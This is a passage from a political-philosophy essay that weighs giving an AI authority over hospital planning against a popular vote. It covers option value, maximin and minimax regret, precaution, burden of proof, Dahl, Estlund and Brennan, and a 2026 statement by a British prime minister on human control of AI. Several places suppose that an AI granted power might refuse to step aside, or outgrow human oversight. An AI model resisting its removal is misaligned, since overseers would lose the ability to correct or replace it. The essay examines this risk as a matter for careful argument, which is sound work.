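2. That argument would be a bad one, because humans could hold power for a while and then pass it to AI.
3. But AI could also hold power for a while and then pass it back to humans.
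4. So it isn't obvious that human control is the less risky place to start.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. This is true, and we can add this risk to the two-period example. Suppose there is a chance *s* that the country would refuse to adopt AI rule even after learning that it was good, perhaps because politicians want to keep their jobs. Waiting and learning is then worth only 6 × (1 − *s*). If *s* is above one third, that is less than the 4 from adopting AI rule permanently. A citizen who appeals to option value is therefore assuming that the country would adopt AI rule if it learned that it was good.

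Step 3 is the weak point. People who refuse to give an AI power this year can change their minds next year, but people who have given it power can get it back only if the AI cooperates or they can force it to. Even if we assume that an AI is honest about hospital deaths, it might still refuse to step aside when asked. So the chance that a country could never remove a bad AI may be much higher than the chance that it would never accept a good one, although nobody has measured either.

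Because of this danger, Bentham's Bulldog recommends that an early handoff be reversible through a legal process, such as a constitutional convention, and that developers train AIs to worry about lock-in. A reversible handoff is the trial worth 8 in the two-period example. The advice is good, but the legal process would have to work even if the AI opposed it.

The essay is less favourable to letting humans overrule an AI case by case. It compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, and warns that humans may be too slow when decisions have to come quickly. If the AI is much better, a veto over every decision would probably make things worse. But a power to dismiss the AI is different. A club can let Carlsen choose all his moves and still decide each year whether he plays on its team.

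### Democratic decisions that nobody can reverse

Voters can make irreversible decisions too. Suppose they favour plan D, which closes forty village hospitals and sells the sites to housebuilders, while the AI recommends plan A, which keeps them open. If the country adopts A and later learns that D would have saved more lives, it can still sell the sites. If it adopts D and later learns that A was better, it can't get the sites back. Option value therefore favours the AI's plan. If the sale affected ten periods and the country could learn the truth after one, voters would need to be more than 91% confident in D, the same threshold as for permanent AI rule.

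A citizen who cares about reversibility should accept this argument from option value. It differs from Burkean caution, which would favour the village hospitals because they are long established, whereas option value would favour them even if they had opened last year.

Popper discusses the most extreme case, in which people vote to establish a dictatorship. He points out that this has happened, and that most constitutions allow something like it, since they let a majority of perhaps two thirds or three quarters change the rules. He thinks no majority, however large, should be able to give up the power to dismiss the government. So he would have to oppose a referendum that gave an AI permanent control of the state, even if 90% voted for it. Someone who thinks that whatever the voters choose is legitimate can't use his argument.

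### Choosing without probabilities

The threshold formula requires a probability, which the minister may be unwilling to give. Two rules let her choose without one. Under maximin, she picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, she picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest.

Suppose the minister knows that 60,000 people will die under D. If the AI is right, 58,500 will die under A, and if it is wrong, 61,000 will.

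| | Deaths if the AI is right | Deaths if the AI is wrong | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan D | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1,500 |
| Plan A | 58,500 | 61,000 | 61,000 | 1,000 |

Maximin selects D, because D's worst result is 60,000 deaths and A's is 61,000. It would still select D if A could save 20,000 lives, because it compares only the worst results. Minimax regret selects A, because wrongly keeping D could cause 1,500 avoidable deaths, while wrongly adopting A could cause only 1,000.

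Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, finds the same contrast in a more general case. A planner knows how well people are doing under the present policy, but the only evidence about a proposed one is the result of an advisory vote in which everyone votes for whichever policy is better for them. Maximin keeps the present policy whatever the result. If welfare runs from 0 to 1, minimax regret selects the proposal when the share voting for it is larger than present welfare. Under this rule, people at 0.8 should change policy only if more than 80% vote for the proposal, while people at 0.3 should change if more than 30% do. Neither majority rule nor a fixed requirement of 60% takes account of how well people are already doing.

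The citizen might use maximin to justify keeping D. But maximin selects D here only because the minister knows what D will do. In the original hospital case neither plan has started, so the effects of D may be uncertain too. Suppose that D would lead to 62,000 deaths if the AI is right and 59,500 if it is wrong, while A would lead to 60,500 either way. The differences in deaths between the plans are the same as before, so minimax regret still selects A. Maximin now selects A as well, because D has the worse worst case. Maximin selects whichever option has the less bad worst case, and that need not be the voters' option.

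Under minimax regret, a country that can divide itself between the plans should do so. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) finds that when either of two options might be better, the rule always leads to a mix of the two. With the figures in the table, the share for A is 1,500 / (1,500 + 1,000), or 60%. If the AI is right, the 40% of the country that kept D loses 600 lives. If it is wrong, the 60% that adopted A also loses 600. So the largest possible regret falls from 1,000 to 600, provided that the effects are proportional to the share of the country on each plan. Dividing the country would also allow a comparison between regions, which a single national plan would not.

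Neither rule avoids arbitrary choices. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) warns that planners who refuse to choose probabilities may instead make an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. If someone adds a scenario in which A causes 5,000 extra deaths, the minimax regret choice switches to D, however unlikely that scenario is.

Anderson and Zachary also warn that regret can depend on options nobody would choose. For example, a plan B might lead to 60,800 deaths if the AI is right and 59,000 if it is wrong. Adding B to the table raises A's largest regret to 2,000, because B does much better than A when the AI is wrong. B's largest regret is 2,300 and D's is still 1,500, so the rule now selects D, although the minister has learned nothing new about A or D. An official who wanted to keep D could do so by adding B to the list.

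### Precaution when every option is risky

If being careful, as many people would advise, means avoiding any plan that might kill people, the minister can neither adopt A nor keep D. The strongest forms of the precautionary principle require regulators to restrict an activity that might be dangerous even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

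In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Sunstein adds that the principle helps only if people concentrate on some risks and ignore others. This fairly describes someone who lists everything that could go wrong with the AI's plan but nothing that could go wrong with the voters' plan.

A defender of precaution can reply that she wants to take special care only with the worst kinds of risk. Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as a kind of insurance. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) analyse a narrower version of the precautionary principle than the one he attacks. Under this version, scientific uncertainty should not delay measures against large and irreversible damage, as long as their cost is acceptable. If permanent AI rule risks such damage and keeping elections doesn't, the narrower principle clearly favours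 keeping elections.

It is a less clear guide when both options risk something irreversible. The OECD uses climate policy as an example. Governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, which seems a reason to wait for better science, but they also can't reverse the warming that happens while they wait. The hospital case is similar. Abandoning plan D wouldn't bring back the patients who had died under it, so the citizen can't call D the safe choice just because the country could abandon it later.

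### A checklist for unequal costs

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which sets out a framework for supervising AI systems, assesses a wrong decision by how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could detect the error before the harm occurs. The threshold formula covers severity and likelihood. Someone who says that one kind of mistake costs more should also say whether the country could reverse the decision, who would have the power to do it, how soon anyone would notice the mistake, and whether delay does harm of its own. The answers differ a good deal between decisions that people might describe as "trusting the AI" or "trusting the voters":

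| Decision | Could the country reverse it? | Who could? | How soon would anyone notice a mistake? | Would delay do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt plan A, with a review in five years | Mostly, at some cost | Parliament | Perhaps never, unless some regions keep D | Yes, if A is better |
| Let the AI plan hospitals for good | Probably not | The AI, if it agreed | Later and later, as human planners retire | Yes, if the AI is better |
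| Let the AI plan hospitals for two years | Yes, if the ministry keeps its planners | Parliament, by not renewing the law | Sooner, with regions for comparison | Yes, if the AI is better |
| Adopt plan D and sell the village hospitals | No | Nobody | Probably after the sale | Yes, if D is better |

Whoever has the power to reverse a decision must also be willing to use it. A legal power to dismiss the AI might go unused if people deferred to the AI as superintelligent. A law that expires after two years helps, because the AI loses its power unless parliament renews the law.

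Such a trial will lead to avoidable deaths whichever plan is better. If half the country keeps plan D for comparison, and A would save 1,000 lives a year nationally, there will be about 1,000 deaths over the two years that A would have prevented. If A is worse than D by the same amount, there will be about as many extra deaths in the half that adopts it.

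## Testing the reply that the burden of proof lies on the AI's side

A citizen who can't show that one kind of mistake costs more can still ask who has to prove what. In a criminal court, the defendant goes free if the prosecution fails to make its case, even if he is guilty. She defends plan D in a similar way:

1. A country may override a vote only if someone has shown that the alternative would do better.
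2. Nobody has shown this about plan A, because nobody can be sure that the AI is right.
3. So the country may not override the vote for plan D.

This reply appeals to the burden of proof, a rule about which side loses if neither makes its case. The symmetry objection does not refute it, because she never claims that D would save more lives. But doubt supports only step 2, and step 1 is what treats the two plans differently. She still has to explain why the burden lies on the AI's side and how heavy it is, because a supporter of the AI could propose the same rule with the plans swapped.

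### Breaking a tie and setting a standard

The lightest burden of proof matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. In an ordinary civil case, for example, the claimant wins if her story is more likely than not. The burden in a criminal case is much heavier, so a defendant who is probably guilty may go free.

The table applies both kinds of burden of proof to a minister with a neutral prior who hears that plan A would save 1,000 lives a year. The heavy burden requires a 90% chance that A is better.

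| AI's standard error | Chance that A is better | Expected gain from A | Choice under a tie-breaking burden | Choice under a 90% burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92% | +500 | A | A |
| 1,000 | 67% | +200 | A | D |
| 2,000 | 55% | +59 | A | D |

The tie-breaking burden never changes the result in plan D's favour here, because none of these cases is a tie. It would matter if the minister were too unsure to settle on a single probability and her estimates ran from −400 to +900. None of Greaves's rules favoured either plan in that case, so a rule that ties go to the voters would settle it. Such a rule needs little defence, since it never makes the minister choose a plan that she expects to lead to more deaths.

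The 90% burden needs a much better defence. With a standard error of 1,000, it makes her give up an expected 200 lives a year. It also makes the choice depend heavily on who carries the burden. If A's chance of being better is between 10% and 90%, D wins when the AI's supporters have to reach 90%, and A wins when D's supporters have to.

By the threshold formula, a 90% standard would be right if wrongly following the AI were nine times as bad as wrongly refusing it. But a citizen who defends the standard this way is repeating the earlier reply that one error is worse than the other. If the burden of proof is a separate reply, it needs a different justification.

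### Imagining that the doubt is gone

One way to test a proposed ground is to suppose everyone knows that plan A would save 1,000 lives a year. If the ground still gives a reason not to override the vote, that reason can't be doubt about the AI.

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, gives an example that passes this test. Nobody may force you to listen to the newest Celine Dion album, even with indisputable proof that you would love it. The protection comes from your freedom to choose your own music, since there is no doubt about the result. If a ground disappears along with the doubt, it depended on the doubt, and its defender has to explain why the doubt counts against only one side.

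### Dahl on guardians

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) starts from the principle that governments should treat every person's good as equal to anyone else's. He admits that this principle is not enough to justify democracy, because a group of experts, whom Plato called guardians, could accept it and promise to rule for everyone's benefit. To reject rule by guardians, Dahl also needs a claim about competence. He relies partly on a heavy burden of proof, presuming that adults should judge their own interests unless someone makes "a highly convincing case" to the contrary.

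The presumption is plausible for people's own interests. A patient knows better than any ministry how much she minds a long journey to hospital. But the voters have already agreed to judge the plans by deaths prevented. They disagree about how many people, mostly strangers, will die under each plan, and being an adult doesn't give anyone special knowledge of that.

Dahl has other reasons for rejecting guardians, and only some of them depend on doubt. He thinks that even when people agree on a goal, such as caring for the homeless, nobody can show that any group has the expertise to say definitely how to achieve it. This reason would no longer apply if the AI's figures were beyond dispute. Until then, it applies to voters too, since they have no definite answers either.

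Dahl's worry about power would remain. He says that even proven knowledge would not make it safe to give guardians control, because rulers whom nobody can check tend to enrich themselves, favour their relatives and silence critics. Even if an AI reports honestly, the company that runs it might use the power to decide for its shareholders' benefit. Dahl also asks how a country would choose its first guardians and how it would remove bad ones, and accurate forecasts of hospital deaths would not answer either question.

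These reasons count mainly against changing the standing procedure. Dahl concludes that no adults are so much better qualified than others that a country should give them "complete and final authority" over its government. He doesn't object to expert advice, and quotes the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". Suppose parliament set aside a referendum result and adopted plan A on the AI's advice. That might be high-handed, but the country would not be ruled by guardians, because parliament would still face the voters at the next election.

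Dahl moves quickly from rejecting guardians to concluding that people should govern themselves. Doubt alone would not justify this step, because people might be unfit to rule together even if nobody is fit to rule alone. His argument also needs the principle of equality that he began with.

### Estlund on what an expert may claim

Estlund challenges the AI's side more directly with his expert/boss fallacy, because he is willing to grant that the expert is right. In his exchange with Caplan at Cato Unbound, he considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, a country could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholics were correct. If the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. Estlund thinks the principle is no better with "economists" in place of "Catholics", and substituting an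 AI doesn't seem to help either.

This argument clearly still works if we remove the doubt. But it shows only that being right is not enough, so Estlund adds a condition. Brennan quotes him as saying nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another without a justification that "all qualified points of view" could accept. Qualified views exclude those of crazy or vicious people but include many mistaken ones. For example, a reasonable citizen might suspect that educated people have hidden biases that outweigh the benefits of their education. Estlund thinks that if a reasonable person could hold this suspicion, that is enough to defeat the claim that the educated should have more power. He does not say that the suspicion is true.

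In the earlier calculations, doubt mattered because it changed the minister's own estimate. Under Estlund's requirement, other people's doubts can defeat the AI's claim to authority whatever the minister believes. When the AI has a standard error of 1,000, a minister with a neutral prior gives plan A a 67% chance of being better, but a citizen who began by expecting A to lose 300 lives gives it only 46%. If her starting point is reasonable, the AI's supporters have not justified its authority to her.

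This objection would fail if there were no doubt about the AI's advice. Brennan considers an exam that citizens would have to pass before voting. He says that no reasonable person could object to the exam, and that it would satisfy Estlund's requirement, if there were indisputable evidence that it identified competent voters. An AI with an indisputable record might satisfy the requirement too, but citizens, and not just the minister, would have to lose their doubts. An AI that was always right would still fail the requirement if the public had no way to check. So doubt has force here because of the idea that a government owes people a justification they can accept, which is an idea about respect or consent.

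In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best", if it's true, seems a much more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He also calls Estlund's requirement very close to a circular defence of democracy. The remark about numbers is a fair reply to someone who thinks majorities are right to rule just because they are majorities, but Estlund wants more from a vote than that, as his coin toss example shows. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because somebody has to say which points of view qualify, and democracy would win by definition if doubts about experts qualified and doubts about voters didn't.

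### Whether democracy meets the same requirement

In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan turns this worry into an argument. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection of Estlund's kind is sound only if it does not rule out every plausible form of government. He then applies the suspicion of hidden bias to voters.

Mulligan grants that crowds can judge well. According to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, if voters decide independently and each has a 52% chance of being right, a majority among more than 2,633 of them is more reliable than a despot who is right 98% of the time. But a reasonable citizen could suspect that voters share biases that cancel out this advantage. Caplan's research, for instance, suggests that voters underestimate the benefits of trade with foreigners. The symmetry objection therefore applies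 to reasonable suspicion too, since if such suspicion is enough to rule out epistocracy, it also rules out democracy.

Mulligan also thinks that Estlund counts too many suspicions as reasonable. Estlund allows a citizen to object that the educated may have some damaging bias even if she has no evidence of it and can't say what it is. Mulligan complains that no evidence could defeat such an objection. The same would be true of an objection to an AI, because even if it predicted a thousand experiments correctly, a citizen could still suspect a flaw that experiments don't reveal. If she would keep that suspicion whatever the evidence, she isn't asking for proof.

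He wants a stricter definition of "reasonable" but leaves it to others to supply one. He does say that a reasonable objection needs some evidence, though it need not be decisive. People who doubt the hospital AI can meet that standard. They could point out that respectable models of refugee resettlement have reported large gains where there were none, and ask whether the AI relies on a model with the same weakness. So they could still object under a stricter definition, but the AI's developers would know what they have to disprove.

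### The presumption against unequal power

Estlund replies to the charge that democracy also fails his requirement. In a passage that Mulligan quotes, he says that unequal voting rights leave some people "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others". A citizen who loses an ordinary vote has to accept one decision, and may be in the majority next time. Estlund thinks that the permanent inequality needs an extra justification, and that without one, voting rights should be equal by default.

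Mulligan rejects this default. He points out that citizens already live under officials and agencies they barely control. He adds that if coercion needs justifying, the default should be no government at all. Neither point seems decisive. Elected politicians can usually replace the head of an agency, and an AI they could replace as easily would threaten equality much less. And Estlund's extra burden applies to the inequality that epistocracy adds by ranking people, not to the coercion it shares with democracy.

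In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) states the presumption more exactly. He thinks people in a democracy are subject to more than their own will, because other people help to make the laws. But the subjection is symmetrical, in that nobody has a legal power over another person that the other lacks over them. Estlund explores the idea that people have a right against asymmetrical subjection. This right would have a clear advantage over the status quo default, because it would not depend on which system is already in place. A country that had let an AI plan its hospitals for forty years would still have to justify the arrangement.

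It is less clear that rule by an AI is asymmetrical in the relevant way. Estlund's examples include extra votes for some citizens and colonial officials who make laws for a colony. An AI would resemble the officials, because it would have power over patients who had none over it. But if the AI doesn't count as a person and no person controls it, every citizen has the same legal power over every other as before. If a company controls it, the company's managers have power over everyone else. The presumption is therefore strongest against an AI that somebody owns, and it applies even if that AI's figures are perfect.

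Estlund accepts that the right has a limit, which he calls a competence gap. Countries deny children the vote because children would vote badly and adults would do sufficiently better. A large enough gap between the AI and the voters might justify an exception in the same way, though Estlund does not say how large. Doubt makes the gap look smaller. Removing the doubt would leave the right in place but might give a good enough reason to override it.

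He also warns against treating a vote as a personal choice. Most people think adults are entitled to make bad decisions about their own lives, but someone who votes for plan D helps decide whether other people live, so her claim to be allowed to make a bad decision is weaker.

### Brennan's burden on the voters

If power over other people needs justifying, so does the power of voters. Brennan points out that each of his fellow citizens has a small share of power over him, and asks what entitles them to it.

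Brennan starts with a jury that pays no attention during a trial and then finds the defendant guilty. The verdict may be correct, but Brennan says that the state would be wrong to enforce it. Telling the defendant that juries usually do better would not help. Brennan generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people. Since governments do all of these things, he argues that voters must be competent too.

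If most voters never looked at any evidence about the plans, a patient who loses her local hospital under plan D could use this principle to complain that they were negligent. Her complaint would stand even if everyone later learned that D was the better plan, because the principle concerns how people decide, not how things turn out. Like Estlund's point about bosses, the principle doesn't depend on doubt about the forecast.

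Brennan denies that he commits the expert/boss fallacy, since he never argues that experts should rule. He argues only that incompetent people should not have power over others, and leaves open who should have it. This is a good defence, but it means that his principle gives no direct support to plan A. He describes a physician who consults a witch doctor and happens to prescribe the right drug. A government that adopted plan A without checking the AI's record would be negligent in the same way as that physician. Voters could satisfy the principle by studying the AI's analysis and the objections to it, even if they then chose D.

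Voters' incompetence can even count against giving the AI authority. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority has to make up for the failings of the people who obey, and that it doesn't do so if they face very similar problems in following the expert. Voters who can't tell a good hospital plan from a bad one may also be unable to tell a good AI from a bad one. The problem is less serious if choosing an adviser is easier than doing the adviser's job. People who play chess badly, for example, can still look up who wins tournaments, but nobody keeps similar records for national hospital plans.

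Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that democracy violates the competence principle, and that an exam for voters violates Estlund's requirement because reasonable people would disagree about where to draw the line. He concludes that the exam is the lesser injustice. He compares it to a minimum voting age, which is slightly unfair to some well-informed 17-year-olds, and universal suffrage to enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

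The comparison with juries depends on how incompetent voters are. Brennan cites some evidence of their incompetence but says he does not aim to demonstrate it fully. His comparison with the voting age also doesn't extend to AI. A 17-year-old gets the vote by waiting, and a citizen who fails the exam can study and retake it, but no amount of study would give her a share of an AI's power to decide.

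### Why a justification may need both parts

A defender of plan D could accept that equality or consent puts the burden on the AI's side and still deny that doubt is irrelevant. A criminal defendant goes free because the jury has doubts and the law resolves doubts in the defendant's favour. The jury needs that rule to know which verdict its doubts support, but the rule would not free someone whose guilt was certain.

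This seems right, and we can work out when it holds. Suppose she thinks respecting the vote is worth giving up at most an expected 300 lives a year. If the AI were certainly right, plan A would save 1,000 lives and she would have to accept it. If the AI's standard error is 1,000, the expected gain falls to 200 and she can keep D. She needs both her respect for the vote and her doubt about the AI to justify this.

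If she thought respecting the vote was worth only 100 lives, she would have to accept A despite the same doubt. If she thought it was worth 1,500, she could keep D even if the AI were certainly right, so she wouldn't need to mention doubt. She needs both the doubt and the value of the vote only if she values the vote at between 200 and 1,000 lives.

She may dislike putting a number on respect, but Dahl's "highly convincing case" and Estlund's competence gap both imply a threshold at which the burden is met. To avoid setting one, she would have to keep the vote however many people died, and Estlund says this kind of absolutism sounds implausible.

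The symmetry objection doesn't defeat a defence with both parts, because the defender no longer treats doubt as evidence for plan D. But she has to explain where the figure of 300 comes from. Someone who doubts the AI exactly as much as she does, but values respecting the vote only for its results, should choose plan A.

Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can be a basis for legitimate political authority. But political decisions, Peter says, often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise, so people still need to be accountable to one another. This argument for accountability depends on doubt about expertise. If an AI became a reliable expert on hospitals, the argument would be weaker for decisions about hospitals, though it might still apply to schools.

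Estlund sees two compatible ways to answer the case for epistocracy. One is to show that equality matters more than better decisions, and the other is to show that democratic decisions are good enough to reduce the experts' advantage. He doubts that the appeal to equality will be enough on its own, so he would add evidence about how well democracy performs.

### "Humans must always retain control"

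Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave an example of a default on 30 November 2026, when he told a committee of MPs that humans have to stay in control of AI. He was talking about the most advanced systems in general, not about policy advice, but his reasons include both doubt and legitimacy.

In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warns that AI may soon be building better versions of itself without human direction, and that people might neither fully understand the changes nor be sure of controlling them. The government's AI Security Institute had written to him the day before. In the session transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham read out the institute's view that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this. It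 also said that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

A lack of proof supports a restriction only if the burden of proof lies on those who want to build the systems. Someone could answer that the institute has no proof of danger either. Burnham's best reply would be that losing control might be irreversible, while a delay would not be. He comes close to this when he mentions a "dangerous tipping point", but he doesn't make the comparison.

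His other reason is that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". That reason would apply even if engineers could guarantee that an AI would do what people wanted.

The difference matters because Burnham says that humans must *always* retain control. If the problem is that nobody can guarantee control without human direction, that doubt justifies the restriction only until somebody can. To justify a permanent restriction, he needs the reason about elected governments, or an argument that no guarantee could ever be good enough.

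Humans can also be in control of an AI without voters being in control. A company's directors or a dictator could completely control an AI and satisfy the principle as he words it, though not his remark about elected governments. A British health minister who adopted plan A on an AI's advice, after voters had chosen D, would not violate the principle, since a human would have made the decision.
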